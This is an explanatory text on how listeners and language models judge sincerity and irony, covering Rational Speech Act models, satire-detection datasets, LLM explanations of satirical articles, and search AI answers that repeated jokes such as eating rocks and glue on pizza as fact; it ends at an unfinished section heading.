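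## A listener model that treats sincerity as a hidden variable

The odds calculation in the first section gives the probability that a speaker is joking, but not what the speaker meant. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, can be used to infer that meaning. It treats understanding as a guess about why a speaker chose these words and not others. Researchers built it to explain how people interpret each other, and some have since combined it with language models.

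### Two listeners and a speaker

RSA starts from an imaginary literal listener, who rules out every possibility that contradicts a remark. A speaker picks the words most likely to lead this listener to the right conclusion. A second, pragmatic listener then works out which meaning would have led such a speaker to choose those words.

In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) illustrate the framework with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may use one word to pick out an object. The literal listener hears "blue" and gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. A speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two times in three, because only one object is a circle, and "blue" one time in three. A speaker who means the blue square has no word that applies only to it, so she says "blue"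 and "square" equally often. The pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the chance that each speaker would say it, 1/2 for the square and 1/3 for the circle, and gives the square a probability of 0.6.

For a meaning m, an utterance u and a context c, the three steps are:

literal listener: L₀(m | c, u) ∝ [1 if u is literally true of m, otherwise 0] × P(m | c)

speaker: S₁(u | c, m) ∝ L₀(m | c, u)^α × P(u | c)

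pragmatic listener: L₁(m | c, u) ∝ S₁(u | c, m) × P(m | c)

The sign ∝ means the results still need to be scaled to add up to 1. P(m | c) is the probability of the meaning before anyone speaks, and P(u | c) is how readily the speaker would use the utterance regardless of what she means. The number α, which is 1 in the example, sets how strongly she prefers informative words.

Suppose someone looks out at a blizzard and says "The weather is amazing." The possible meanings are that the weather is terrible, bad, ok, good or amazing. Only "amazing" fits the literal words, so the literal listener gives "terrible" a probability of 0. A speaker who means "terrible" therefore never says "amazing", because it could not lead the literal listener to her meaning. The pragmatic listener multiplies the speaker's probability of saying "amazing" if she means "terrible", which is 0, by the prior probability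 of "terrible". Even if that prior is 0.999, the result is 0. All the probability goes to "amazing", and the listener concludes that the speaker likes the blizzard.

### Conveying a feeling instead of a fact

Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, fixed this by changing what the speaker is trying to get across. In their model, the speaker may want to convey the state of the weather, or whether she feels good or bad about it (valence), or how strongly she feels (arousal). She chooses words that give the literal listener the right answer on that one topic, and doesn't care what he concludes about the others. The pragmatic listener does not know the topic q, so he adds up the possibilities:

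L(s, A | u) ∝ P(s) × P(A | s) × Σ_q P(q) × S(u | s, A, q)

Here s is the weather and A is the speaker's feelings about it.

Suppose the sun is shining and a speaker says "The weather is terrible!" The literal listener would correctly conclude that she feels strongly, since people have strong feelings about both terrible and amazing weather. The pragmatic listener knows that the weather is almost certainly not terrible, so he infers that she was conveying the strength of her feeling, and that the feeling is delight. When Kao and Goodman removed arousal (the strength of the feeling) from the model, it could still take "terrible" as an exaggeration of "bad", but on a beautiful day it took the word literally, because a happy speaker had no reason to use it.

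To get realistic priors, Kao and Goodman showed 49 people nine photographs of weather and asked how a person looking at each view would rate it and feel about it. Another 59 people saw the same views with a remark and judged what the speaker really thought. The full model's estimates of the weather correlated with theirs at 0.86, though noise in the answers limited any model to about 0.90. A purely literal model reached only 0.38, but one that used only the photograph reached 0.79. On whether the speaker felt good or bad, the full model reached 0.96 and the photograph-only model 0.84. So most of the fit came from context, and Kao and Goodman also tuned three of the model's parameters to the answers they were predicting.

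The fix depends on the modeller knowing which feelings are relevant. This is manageable for remarks about the weather, but it is harder when a teacher sarcastically calls a pupil "really sharp", because the teacher might be venting frustration, trying to amuse a colleague or using a stock phrase.

### Adding the strategy

Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, leave the speaker's motives out. They add a hidden variable r, the rhetorical strategy, which might be sincere, ironic or hyperbolic. In place of the test of literal truth, each strategy has a function f_r(c, m, u), with values from 0 to 1, for how well the meaning fits the words under that strategy:

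L₀(m | c, u, r) ∝ f_r(c, m, u) × P(m | c)

For "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard, the ironic function gives "terrible" a 1 and "amazing" a 0. The hyperbolic function gives "good" a 1. The speaker and the pragmatic listener work as before, once for each strategy, and the last step averages over the strategies:

P(m | c, u) = Σ_r P(m | c, u, r) × P(r | c, u)

The final term is the probability of the strategy given the context and the remark, which is the listener's judgement of whether the speaker means it. (RSA)² shows what follows from that judgement, but the judgement itself has to come from outside the model.

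Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues prove that the framework is flexible enough to express any model of Kao and Goodman's type, but the reverse is not true. However, it explains less, because in Kao and Goodman's model the reversed meaning follows from what the speaker wants to convey, whereas in (RSA)² researchers write the reversal into the function or train a program to learn it.

### The same remark with and without the weather

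An example with invented numbers shows how much a listener's interpretation depends on context. Suppose the speaker thinks the weather is terrible, ok or amazing, and one weather remark in ten is ironic. Sincere speakers call the weather "amazing" exactly when they think it is, and ironic speakers do so exactly when they think it is terrible.

Suppose that in a blizzard the prior probability is 0.90 that the speaker hates the weather, 0.01 that the speaker loves it, and 0.09 for the third opinion. The probability that the speaker is ironic and hates the weather is 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.090, and the probability that the speaker is sincere and loves it is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Only these two combinations produce the remark, so the probability of irony given the remark is 0.090 / 0.099, or 0.91.

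If the listener reads the same remark in a message and doesn't know what the weather was like, the priors might be 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. The two products are then 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 and 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18, so the probability of irony is 0.10.

| | Blizzard | Weather unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is ironic, P(r = ironic given c, u) | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Speaker thinks the weather is terrible | 0.91 | 0.10 |
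| Speaker thinks the weather is amazing | 0.09 | 0.90 |

If the listener doesn't know the weather, the remark doesn't change the probability of irony, because the words fit a delighted sincere speaker and a miserable ironic one equally well. Taking the message literally is then the best available guess, and it will be wrong about one time in ten.

The assumed rate of irony also matters much more when context is missing. If one remark in three were ironic, the probability of irony would rise from 0.91 to 0.98 in the blizzard, but from 0.10 to 0.33 when the weather is unknown.

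### Results on people's judgements

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues first tested (RSA)² without a language model, on the ironic weather data. On average, its probabilities for each meaning differed from people's by 0.123, compared with 0.128 for Kao and Goodman's model. The improvement is very small, even though (RSA)² had more help. A small neural network learned its strategy functions from part of the data, and P(r | c, u) came from people's own ratings of how ironic each remark was.

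A second dataset contained remarks about prices, such as "The electric kettle costs 1001 dollars". Here (RSA)² used a probability of 1/4 for each of four strategies, whatever the remark, and did slightly worse than the earlier model (0.047 against 0.044). Equal weights give even "The kettle costs 51 dollars" a one-in-four chance of being an understatement, which few listeners would believe.

### Getting the probabilities from a language model

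For remarks on other subjects, they used PragMega, a set of short stories with multiple-choice questions about what a character meant. They added 25 ironic stories to the 25 it already had, then wrote a second version of each, changing the facts so that the same remark was sincere. In one ironic story, Bruce says "I love how clean your room is" to children who have not cleaned it. In the sincere version, they have. Half of the 100 stories served as the test set.

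Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered the questions. The researchers took the probability it gave to each option number and averaged over different orders of the options. One prompt asked what the character meant, and another asked whether the character was "Sincere" or "Not Sincere". Using the word "irony" made the answers worse. A third prompt gave the story without the remark, to obtain P(m | c). A second small model, Llama 3.1-8B, generated 50 other remarks the character might have made, which the speaker step needs.

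To obtain P(m | c, u, r), they told Mistral which strategy to assume. One version of the prompt told it to take the character literally even if that contradicted the story, and the other told it that the character meant the opposite. Mistral followed the first instruction only halfway. When the remark was ironic, it still gave the literal meaning only about half the probability. It followed the second much more closely, and appears to have left sincere remarks with only 0.16 on their true, literal meaning. (The published table assigns the 0.16 to the opposite meaning, but the overall averages then do not add up.)

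The table below shows the average probability of the correct meaning over 25 ironic and 25 sincere stories. The literal listener in the first row is Mistral's direct answer.

| Method | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| RSA without strategies | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| (RSA)², each strategy weighted by its probability | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| (RSA)², only the likelier strategy | 0.85 | 0.84 |

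The last row treats the more likely strategy as certain. It leads partly because an average of this kind rewards overconfidence. A reader who is right to be 70% sure scores 0.58 on average by saying 0.7, and 0.70 by saying 1. The Brier score from the first section would penalise the second answer more.

The average also obscures that the best version of (RSA)² did better than Mistral's direct answers on ironic stories but worse on sincere ones. On ironic stories, (RSA)² gave the correct meaning a probability of about 0.93, compared with 0.48 for the direct answers. On sincere stories, it gave the correct meaning 0.77, compared with 0.95. If only one remark in ten were ironic, the direct answers would average 0.90 and (RSA)² 0.79. With these probabilities, (RSA)² has the higher average only when more than about 29% of remarks are ironic.

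Mistral was weakest at judging whether a remark was sincere. It gave irony a probability of 0.88 when the remark was ironic, but still 0.45 when the remark was sincere. The models in the sarcasm tests also tended to detect sarcasm in sincere remarks.

Recursive reasoning about speakers, the core of RSA, contributed little. When the researchers made all meanings equally likely in advance, the pragmatic listener's score fell from 0.80 to 0.44, so most of its success came from prior estimates of what someone in that situation would probably want to say. The researchers attributed this to the 50 alternative remarks, mostly plain statements such as "Her scores were well below average."

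A larger model may do well with a simpler method. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) gave GPT-4o the original PragMega questions. It did worse than people on irony, but matched them when the prompt included a summary of the philosopher Paul Grice's theory, which explains irony as an open breach of the rule that speakers tell the truth. The test left out the sincere versions of the stories, so it can't show whether the same prompt also makes the model mistake sincere remarks for irony.

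### Whether models reason this way unprompted

A model could reach the right answers without anything like RSA inside it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assertion and Belief* by asking 12 recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, whether a character called Robin made sense when she said things like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox.

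The models mostly recognised that Robin did not, and they detected when she wasn't asserting anything. When she read the first half aloud from a worksheet and added her own comment, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and by 40 without it.

Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what Robin would say in 12 situations and, separately, which situations she might be in when she said each sentence. In RSA the two sets of answers have to match, because the listener infers the situation from what the speaker would say in it, but the models' answers often didn't match. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but cannot make herself believe it. Most of the models answered that she would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that", yet they accepted her situation as one in which she might say it. This kind of mismatch was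 more common in every model family with reasoning switched on. Moore's name appeared in more than 89% of some models' written reasoning, which suggests that they were recalling a famous example.

The result may not fully carry over to ordinary ironic remarks, which involve no famous name for a model to recall. But *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) also reports that, on other tasks, many models are better at judging whether a reply is appropriate than at producing an appropriate one. RSA therefore looks more useful as a procedure to run on top of a model than as a description of what the model does.

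### Who supplies the strategies

(RSA)² considers only the strategies on its list, which in the PragMega test were "literal" and "irony", with irony defined as meaning the opposite of what is said. This definition leaves out ironic questions, such as the one the diner asks about the restaurant's business card. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous say that an ironic speaker also conveys a dismissive attitude to what she says, so a listener who works out only that the food was bad has not recognized that she is mocking it.

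A more basic problem is that the prompt about sincerity defines a character as sincere if what they say is consistent with the story. By that definition, someone who calls the weather amazing during a blizzard is "not sincere", even if they are a skier who loves blizzards or have not looked outside. PragMega+, the researchers' enlarged dataset, does not expose this problem, because all its false remarks are ironic and a model can therefore succeed by checking each remark against the facts.

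(RSA)² does not account for lies either. A liar wants the listener to accept the literal meaning, so (RSA)² correctly interprets a lie as literal, but it has no variable for whether the speaker believes it. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) drops RSA's usual assumption that speakers are cooperative and adds a variable for whether the speaker is honest or deceptive.

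Researchers can also try to build the list automatically. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues clustered alternative remarks by similarity and treated each cluster as a strategy. The better version gave the correct meaning a probability of 0.91 on ironic stories but only 0.41 on sincere ones. Zheng and colleagues instead prompted their 12 models for reasons Robin might have said each sentence, then reduced about 10,500 suggestions per sentence to the 12 situations, which included teasing, misspeaking and reading aloud. This list was much richer, but people still had to check the groups by hand.

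### From a remark to an article

Scontras and colleagues note that RSA models generally work on one whole utterance at a time. The modeller has to list the utterance's possible meanings and the other things the speaker could have said. Four meanings are enough for Bruce's comment about the room, but nobody can sensibly list the possible meanings of a 600-word article or the other articles its author might have written.

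Assuming a single strategy for the whole text would also be wrong for satire that contains sincere claims, like John Oliver's segment on FIFA. If each of 20 sentences could be sincere or ironic, there would be 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. The sentences are not independent, since an obviously absurd line makes the next one more likely to be ironic. An extended model could add a hidden variable for the kind of publication, which would set the odds that each sentence is sincere. If an article appeared without its masthead, the reader would have to infer the kind of publication from the text too.

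## Satirical news articles from The Onion and other outlets

The publication an article comes from is usually the best evidence of whether its author meant it. Researchers who want thousands of examples of satire therefore take them from outlets such as The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, and label everything from there "satire" and everything from a news agency "real". This method is quick, and the labels are probably more accurate than those in most sarcasm datasets, because the editors say openly whether they publish satire or news. But each outlet also has its own favourite phrases, punctuation rules and typical article length, and a program can score well by learning to recognise these instead of the satire.

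*Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire* (2019) describes how social media companies' efforts against misinformation led them to flag legitimate satire, and how Facebook responded by adding a "Satire" label. An item could qualify because it came from a known satirical publication, which can be checked against a list of outlets, or because a reasonable person would recognise the irony or humour in it, which requires someone to read the article. Researchers have mostly labelled their datasets by outlet, hoping to train programs that can recognise irony or humour in the article itself.

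### Early datasets

Burfoot and Baldwin (2009), in *Automatic Satire Detection*, introduced the task to computational linguistics with 4,000 news-agency reports and 233 satirical articles. They chose satire about people and events in the real reports, then removed the outlets' names, editorial notes and formatting quirks by hand. Their program mainly used the words in each article. The best version also ran web searches that combined the names of the people and organisations in an article, since an odd combination should return few pages. It correctly identified 69 of the 100 satirical articles in the test and wrongly flagged about 4 of the 1,495 real ones, for an F-score of 0.80. The satire it missed tended to be subtle and to require detailed knowledge of the people involved.

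The low number of false alarms may just mean that agency reports are easy to recognise. The two sample articles in the paper are also more than a decade apart. The real one previews a United Nations conference held in Cairo in 1994, and the satirical one features Ben Bernanke as chairman of the Federal Reserve, a post he took up in 2006. If the rest of the collection had a similar gap, the names in an article would help to date it and so to predict its label.

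Rubin and colleagues paired each satirical article in their main set with a real one from the same country on a similar subject. For example, they paired a Canadian satire about humans as an invasive species with a Toronto Star report on an invasive beetle. With 360 articles in all, their best program had a precision of 90% and a recall of 84%. Adding punctuation counts to a program based on words raised its F-score from 0.82 to 0.87, and no combination of features scored higher. They suggest that satirists put extra clauses into quotations for comic effect. But they chose the test articles at random, so outlets such as The Onion could appear in both training and test data, and the program may partly have learned how The Onion punctuates.

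Half of the test articles were satirical. If only one article in 20 were satirical, roughly a third of the articles that a program with the same error rates flagged as satire would actually be satire.

Golbeck, Mauriello and colleagues (2018), in *Fake News vs Satire*, compared satire with fabricated stories instead of real news. They collected 283 fabricated and 203 satirical stories about American politics, taking no more than five from any website so that a program would gain little from learning one site's style. A simple program based on word counts got 79% right, compared with 58% for answering "fabricated" every time, but the collection left out borderline cases. Many of the fabricated-news sites carried a disclaimer calling themselves satire, although nothing in their articles was satirical, and used it as an excuse when accused of publishing fake news. Labeling stories by how these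 sites describe themselves would therefore wrongly mark fabricated stories as satire.

### Learning the outlet instead of the joke

McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, trained a neural network on about 330,000 German articles from 4 newspapers and 11 satirical outlets. They looked at its attention weights, which indicate how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. In one article from the German satirical site Der Postillon, the network gave a high weight to "dpo". The site marks its stories with this label, a play on the name of the news agency dpa.

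Within this dataset, "dpo" is an excellent clue, since Der Postillon supplied 53% of the satirical articles. If all of its articles contained the tag and no others did, the tag would prove that an article was satire, and its absence would roughly halve the odds of satire (a likelihood ratio of 0.47 to 1). A network that learned this would also lower the odds for articles from satirical sites outside its training data, where the absence of "dpo" is not evidence either way.

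McHardy and colleagues tried to make the network ignore the outlet. They added a second classifier that tried to name the outlet, using the same internal summary of the article as the satire classifier. Training then adjusted the part of the network that produces the summary, with parameters θ, by this rule:

θ ← θ − η(∂J_satire/∂θ − λ ∂J_outlet/∂θ)

J_satire and J_outlet measure the errors of the two classifiers, η is the size of each adjustment, and λ sets how much the outlet error counts. The minus sign in front of λ makes the summary less useful for identifying the outlet, while the rest of the rule makes it more useful for detecting satire.

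With λ at 0.2, the F-score for identifying the outlet fell from 0.49 to 0.40, close to the 0.38 achieved by always guessing the most common newspaper, while the F-score for satire fell only from 0.67 to 0.66. With λ at 0.7, the satire score dropped to 0.57, which McHardy and colleagues attribute to cues that are useful for both tasks.

In the article with "dpo", the new network ignored the tag and focused on the words for "the series of murders", which don't seem very funny either. It did better on a sentence about letting refugees' families join them only if they brought their mothers-in-law, where it focused on the humorous part. These are only two examples. McHardy and colleagues expected the original network to do badly on unfamiliar outlets, but they didn't test either network on one.

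A simpler safeguard is to put all of an outlet's articles in either the training data or the test data. This has to be done for real newspapers as well as satirical sites. McHardy and colleagues point out that an earlier English dataset split only the satirical sites this way, so a program could have learned to recognise six ordinary news sites and called everything else satire.

Ionescu and Chifu (2021), in *FreSaDa*, collected 11,570 French articles from two satirical and two ordinary news sites, then trained classifiers on one site of each kind and tested them on the other two. A classifier built on CamemBERT, a French language model, correctly labelled 96.5% of full articles as satirical or ordinary, and 97.5% when it could also use unlabelled articles from the test sites. On headlines alone, no version did better than 74%.

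The program may have scored high on full articles without understanding satire, since a much cruder program that recorded only which seven-character strings an article contained still got 91%. For the cruder program, strings from the names of months and weekdays were often signs of real news, while strings from the French words for "editorial office" and "several" were signs of satire. These seem to be habits of the genre more than of one site, so they carry over to a new site, but a satirist could get around some of them by adding a date. The test also included only one satirical site, so it's hard to know how well the program would do on a third.

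Maronikolakis, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Political Parody in Social Media*, applied the same safeguard to individual authors by keeping each politician and the matching parodist together in either the training or the test data. They collected 131,666 tweets from politicians and from accounts that parodied them, and labelled each tweet according to its account. One parody of Boris Johnson, for example, said how spacious hospitals would be once poor people could not afford them. The hashtag #imwithme came from a single parody account. With a random split, it could have helped a program recognise that account's other tweets, but here it could not help because all of the account's tweets were in the same set.

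The best model, RoBERTa, correctly classified 90% of tweets from accounts that were not in its training data. Its F-score was still 0.85 to 0.88 when the politicians in the training and test sets came from different countries or were of different genders. Maronikolakis and colleagues did not run a random split for comparison, so it is unknown how much one would have inflated the score.

Their model also seems to have relied mostly on style. Parodists wrote "I", "me" and "dude" more often, and politicians wrote "our", "today" and "meeting". The model classified a real tweet by Barack Obama as parody, probably because he was teasing Senate leaders about the end of summer. It classified as real a tweet from a fake Mitt Romney account that asked Americans to choose between another term like the one just ending and one that would be "staggeringly worse". The tweet sounds like a campaign speech,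 but both choices are bad.

### Satire or fabricated news on Reddit

Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, studied the same question as Golbeck and colleagues with far more data. They used 20,000 post titles from Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts. Half were labelled "Satire/Parody". The other half, which served as fake news, was split equally between "Misleading Content" and "Manipulated Content". The titles averaged 83 characters.

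Ten small language models were trained to distinguish the satirical half of the titles from the fake news half. MiniLM, with 33 million parameters, had the highest accuracy, 87.6%, just ahead of the larger RoBERTa at 87.4%. TinyBERT, with only 4.4 million parameters, got 82.4%. The models' probabilities were also fairly informative, with Brier scores from 0.094 to 0.131, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5. RoBERTa recognised 92% of the satire but only 83% of the fake news, and mislabelled the other 17% as satire.

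These scores probably do not measure the ability to tell satire from fabricated news. Chhetri and colleagues divided the posts at random within each label, and do not report any attempt to keep all posts from one source in either the training or the test data. They also do not explain how the posts in Fakeddit were labeled. If the labels were based on the forum or outlet that a post came from, the models could have learned the typical wording of each forum's titles. Fakeddit also includes images, which the models never saw, and in posts with manipulated content the deception may be in the image.

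TinyBERT finished only five points behind the best model, which also suggests that wording alone was enough to classify most titles. Chhetri and colleagues argue that small gaps between models don't make the task trivial, because the weaker and stronger models often failed on the same titles. Those may be the titles that can't be classified by wording alone. Testing the models on posts from sources absent from training would help decide between these readings. The French programs scored only 74% on headlines when training and testing used different outlets, but their task was to tell satire from real news, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

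### Explaining articles from the Betoota Advocate

A model's explanation of a satirical article might show whether it understood the joke, which a label does not. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, asked models to explain 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. Each model could search the web before naming the satire's real target (an event, a person or a general phenomenon) and explaining the satire.

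The researchers compared two prompts. In the first, they simply asked the model to explain what the article was satirising. In the second, they used the literary critic Wayne Booth's idea of an unreliable narrator, telling the model that a satirical article has a straight-faced narrator whose account differs from what the writer thinks. The model had to choose one of four narrator types (such as the "naif", who does not see that anything is wrong), describe the narrator's account, state the writer's real view and explain how the difference between them creates the satire.

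Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores on Betoota articles. The first four models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The last two are from OpenAI and were among the most capable available. The OpenAI models explained only 100 articles.

| Model | Target, plain prompt | Target, narrator prompt | Explanation, plain prompt | Explanation, narrator prompt |
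|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.00 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 2.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.76 | 1.97 | 2.75 | 3.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.03 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 3.06 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.68 | 1.97 | 2.83 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.08 | 4.14 | 4.91 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.48 | 4.54 | 4.98 | 5.00 |

The narrator prompt improved the small models' explanations but did little to help them identify the target. About half of their answers got the lowest target score, often because they treated the article's invented people and events as real. In one Betoota article, Bianca Sutton pauses her scrolling to announce that she will read 20 books this year. With the narrator prompt, a model correctly explained that the writer expected her to change nothing, which the judge scored 5. But the same answer described Sutton as a real influencer with more than 38,000 Instagram followers and a job in recruitment.

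Another Betoota article called Canada a struggling "minnow nation" that had surprised everyone with a gold medal at the Winter Olympics. The model correctly identified the athlete as the skier Mikaël Kingsbury but treated Canada as an underdog. Its explanation still scored 4. In both cases, the model described the article as not meant literally, then treated part of it as fact. A test that checked only whether the model recognized the satire would have missed this error.

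The prompts may have encouraged these errors. Both told the model to describe the real-world event, person or phenomenon and to "name the actual people, dates, or events involved". An article about people who announce reading plans has no actual person to name, so a model following this instruction may name someone anyway. The GPT-5.6 models had the same instructions and did much better, so the wording cannot fully explain the errors.

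In a side experiment, a small model first marked each sentence as real or exaggerated. This lowered the target scores in 14 of 16 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the marks made models less likely to use the exaggerated sentences, even when those sentences referred to a real event. Satirists often exaggerate real events, so labeling each sentence does not separate fact from invention much better than labeling the whole article.

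Mentioning an unreliable narrator was unnecessary. A control prompt with the same four steps but no mention of narrators produced explanations that were rated better than the narrator prompt's in 7 of 8 comparisons. Dividing the task into steps seems to have helped the small models, or at least raised their scores. The control prompt also produced the longest answers, and the judge may have given higher scores to long answers that followed the requested outline.

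The scores depend on a single judge, which saw the article and the answer but no reference answer. Three of the paper's authors checked the judge by grading 50 of Llama's answers about Betoota articles. They agreed well with each other on the target (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on the explanation (0.36). Their agreement was slightly below zero on whether the model had described the narrator's account accurately. The judge was stricter than they were, giving these answers an average target score of 1.98, compared with their 2.70.

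The most trustworthy result is therefore the large gap on targets, where the small models scored about 2 and GPT-5.6 scored 4.1 to 4.5, although nobody checked the judge's grades for the GPT-5.6 answers. The explanation scores near 5 are less informative, because people could not agree on that measure and scores so close to the maximum don't distinguish good explanations from excellent ones.

All the small models identified the narrator type more accurately for The Onion than for Betoota, according to the judge. Familiarity with American satire could explain this, but differences in style or subject could too, since there was only one outlet per country. For both outlets, Llama and Qwen2.5 labelled most narrators as naifs, while Mistral labelled most as "madmen", who care far too much about something trivial.

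### When nobody has said that it is satire

Gupta and colleagues told the model in both prompts that the article was satire. In the earlier odds calculation, this amounts to setting the prior probability of satire to 1. The model then has to find the joke, which is much easier than working out whether there is one. A user who pastes an article into a chat may not mention that it is satire. There was also no such notice on the web page when a search tool repeated The Onion's article on eating rocks as advice.

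One Betoota headline in the study is about corporations that cover themselves in rainbows every year but are not keen to bail out Mardi Gras. When told that this was satire, a model explained the corporate hypocrisy well. Without the outlet's name, the headline could belong to a sincere opinion column. The satirist presumably means the criticism too, as John Oliver did in his segment on FIFA.

A fair test of detection would mix satire with true stories that sound absurd, and would ask for a probability so that the answer could reflect uncertainty. It would also have to hide the outlet. Burfoot and Baldwin could do this by deleting the outlet's name from the text, but a large language model may have memorized the article and its source during training, so the articles would need to be newer than the model's training data. GPT-5.6's scores suggest that it would do well on such a test, because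 naming the real event behind a satirical story takes much of the knowledge needed to notice that the story departs from it. But the scores don't measure how often it would mistake a strange true story for satire.

### How human readers do

Burfoot and Baldwin thought that a human reader would recognise most of their satirical articles from the headline alone, but they already knew which articles were satirical because they had collected them from satirical websites. When Golbeck and colleagues had a second researcher check each story, agreement was 84% (kappa = 0.69), even though the stories were meant to be clear cases.

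Gupta and colleagues note that people do not always understand satirical news, citing a 2023 comparison of beliefs in satirical and non-satirical falsehoods by Shannon Poulsen, Robert Bond and Kelly Garrett. Rubin and colleagues describe a 2009 study of The Colbert Report, a television programme in which the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative commentator. Conservative viewers tended to think he was sincere, while liberal viewers tended to recognise the satire. A viewer who already agrees with the literal statement has less reason to find it absurd. Models might have a similar weakness if they judge sincerity by how plausible they rate a claim.

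People can also mistake satire for sincere writing when the evidence is one click away. Maronikolakis and colleagues mention that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, cited a tweet from a parody of Michael Flynn as real. Twitter required parody accounts to identify themselves in both their name and their profile, but someone quoting a tweet can leave out both. Rubin and colleagues note that social media sites show every shared story in the same format, whether it comes from The Onion or The New York Times, and cite a poll in which only 60% of Americans said they read past the headline. The other 40% judge satire from about as much text as the French programs had when their accuracy fell to 74%.

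## Search answers that repeated jokes and hoaxes as fact

In the satire experiments, researchers chose the articles and gave them to the model. A search system finds its own material, and many people who read its answer never open the page behind it. In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are answers that a language model writes from web pages and that appear above the ordinary results. Google's *AI Overviews*, a post about the feature's first mistakes, explains that the model works with the search ranking systems and shows only information that top web results support. An answer can meet that standard and still be wrong if one of those results is a joke.

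### Rocks and glue

The Onion's article about rocks is a mock news report from Berkeley, California, in which university geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day. A Dr Joseph Granger says a serving can range from a handful of dust to a five-pound cobblestone, and suggests hiding the rocks in peanut butter or ice cream. The report ends with several overzealous Americans in hospital after trying to eat boulders.

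Google cited ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), a page on a geological software company's website that reproduced the passage from The Onion. The company posted it because the geophysicist in The Onion's photograph was one of its advisers. The page linked to the full article and kept the jokes about the cobblestone, the ice cream and the boulders, but it lacked The Onion's masthead.

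Gruber (2024) recorded an AI Overview that answered "how many rocks should i eat" by saying that UC Berkeley geologists recommended at least one small rock per day, for the minerals and vitamins. It added that some people advise against eating pebbles regularly because they can get stuck in the large intestine. The answer kept the university but left out the boulders, so its readers had fewer clues that the advice was a joke than readers of ResFrac's page. It also presented the joke as one side of a disagreement about diet. Many screenshots of absurd AI Overviews that month were fakes, but Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reports a first-hand search that returned a recommendation of one to three rocks a day.

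The glue answer came from a more ordinary search, "cheese not sticking to pizza". Among other tips, the answer suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce to make it tackier. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced the tip to an 11-year-old Reddit post by a user called Fucksmith. Apart from the advice itself, the username and the forum were the best signs that the writer was joking, and neither appeared in the text of the answer.

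*The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) describes a report by The Verge that in June Google was still giving the glue advice to people who asked how much glue to put on pizza, but now cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake. That article was a sincere report of the advice, not a recommendation, so a system could have judged its sincerity correctly and still made this error. When Roytburg's colleagues at Fortune tried similar searches, no AI Overview appeared.

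Google blamed the rocks answer on a "data void", a subject with little good material on the web, and the glue answer on sarcastic or "troll-y" forum posts. It announced more than a dozen technical changes. It would detect nonsensical questions better, include less satire and humour, rely less on user-generated content that could mislead, and restrict AI Overviews for searches where they had not been helpful. Most of these changes keep jokes away from the model or stop it from answering. They would work equally well with a model that could not recognise jokes, so better answers would not show that the model had become better at recognising them.

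### An April Fools' story about roundabouts

Ben Black runs Cwmbran Life, a community news site for a new town in Wales, and publishes a fake story most years on 1 April. In 2020 he reported that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He invented the figure and a quotation from a resident. According to the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*, he marked the article as a prank that afternoon.

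The claim itself is plausible, since planners do put a lot of roundabouts in new towns and some town must have the most. A reader's main clues that it was a joke were the date, the notice and Black's record of similar stories, such as ones about a Hollywood-style sign on a mountain and a nudist cold-water swimming club. A website that copies only the claim leaves these clues out.

A larger national news site copied the story the next day without permission. Black asked the site to remove it, and TechSpot reports that the site refused. In 2025 he searched for his old stories and found an AI Overview stating that Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. An article below it from LearnDrive, a website for learner drivers, made the same claim. The word "reportedly" indicates that the claim is second-hand, but not that the first person to report it made it up. Google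 said it was looking into the matter.

Accounts differ on when Black added the notice. The BBC quotes him as saying that he changed the article the day he published it, and TechSpot also dates the change to 2020. Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True* says he added the notice after he found the AI Overview in 2025, in which case a system that read the page before then would not have seen one. The BBC account is probably right, given the direct quote and TechSpot's matching date.

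### Bixonimania

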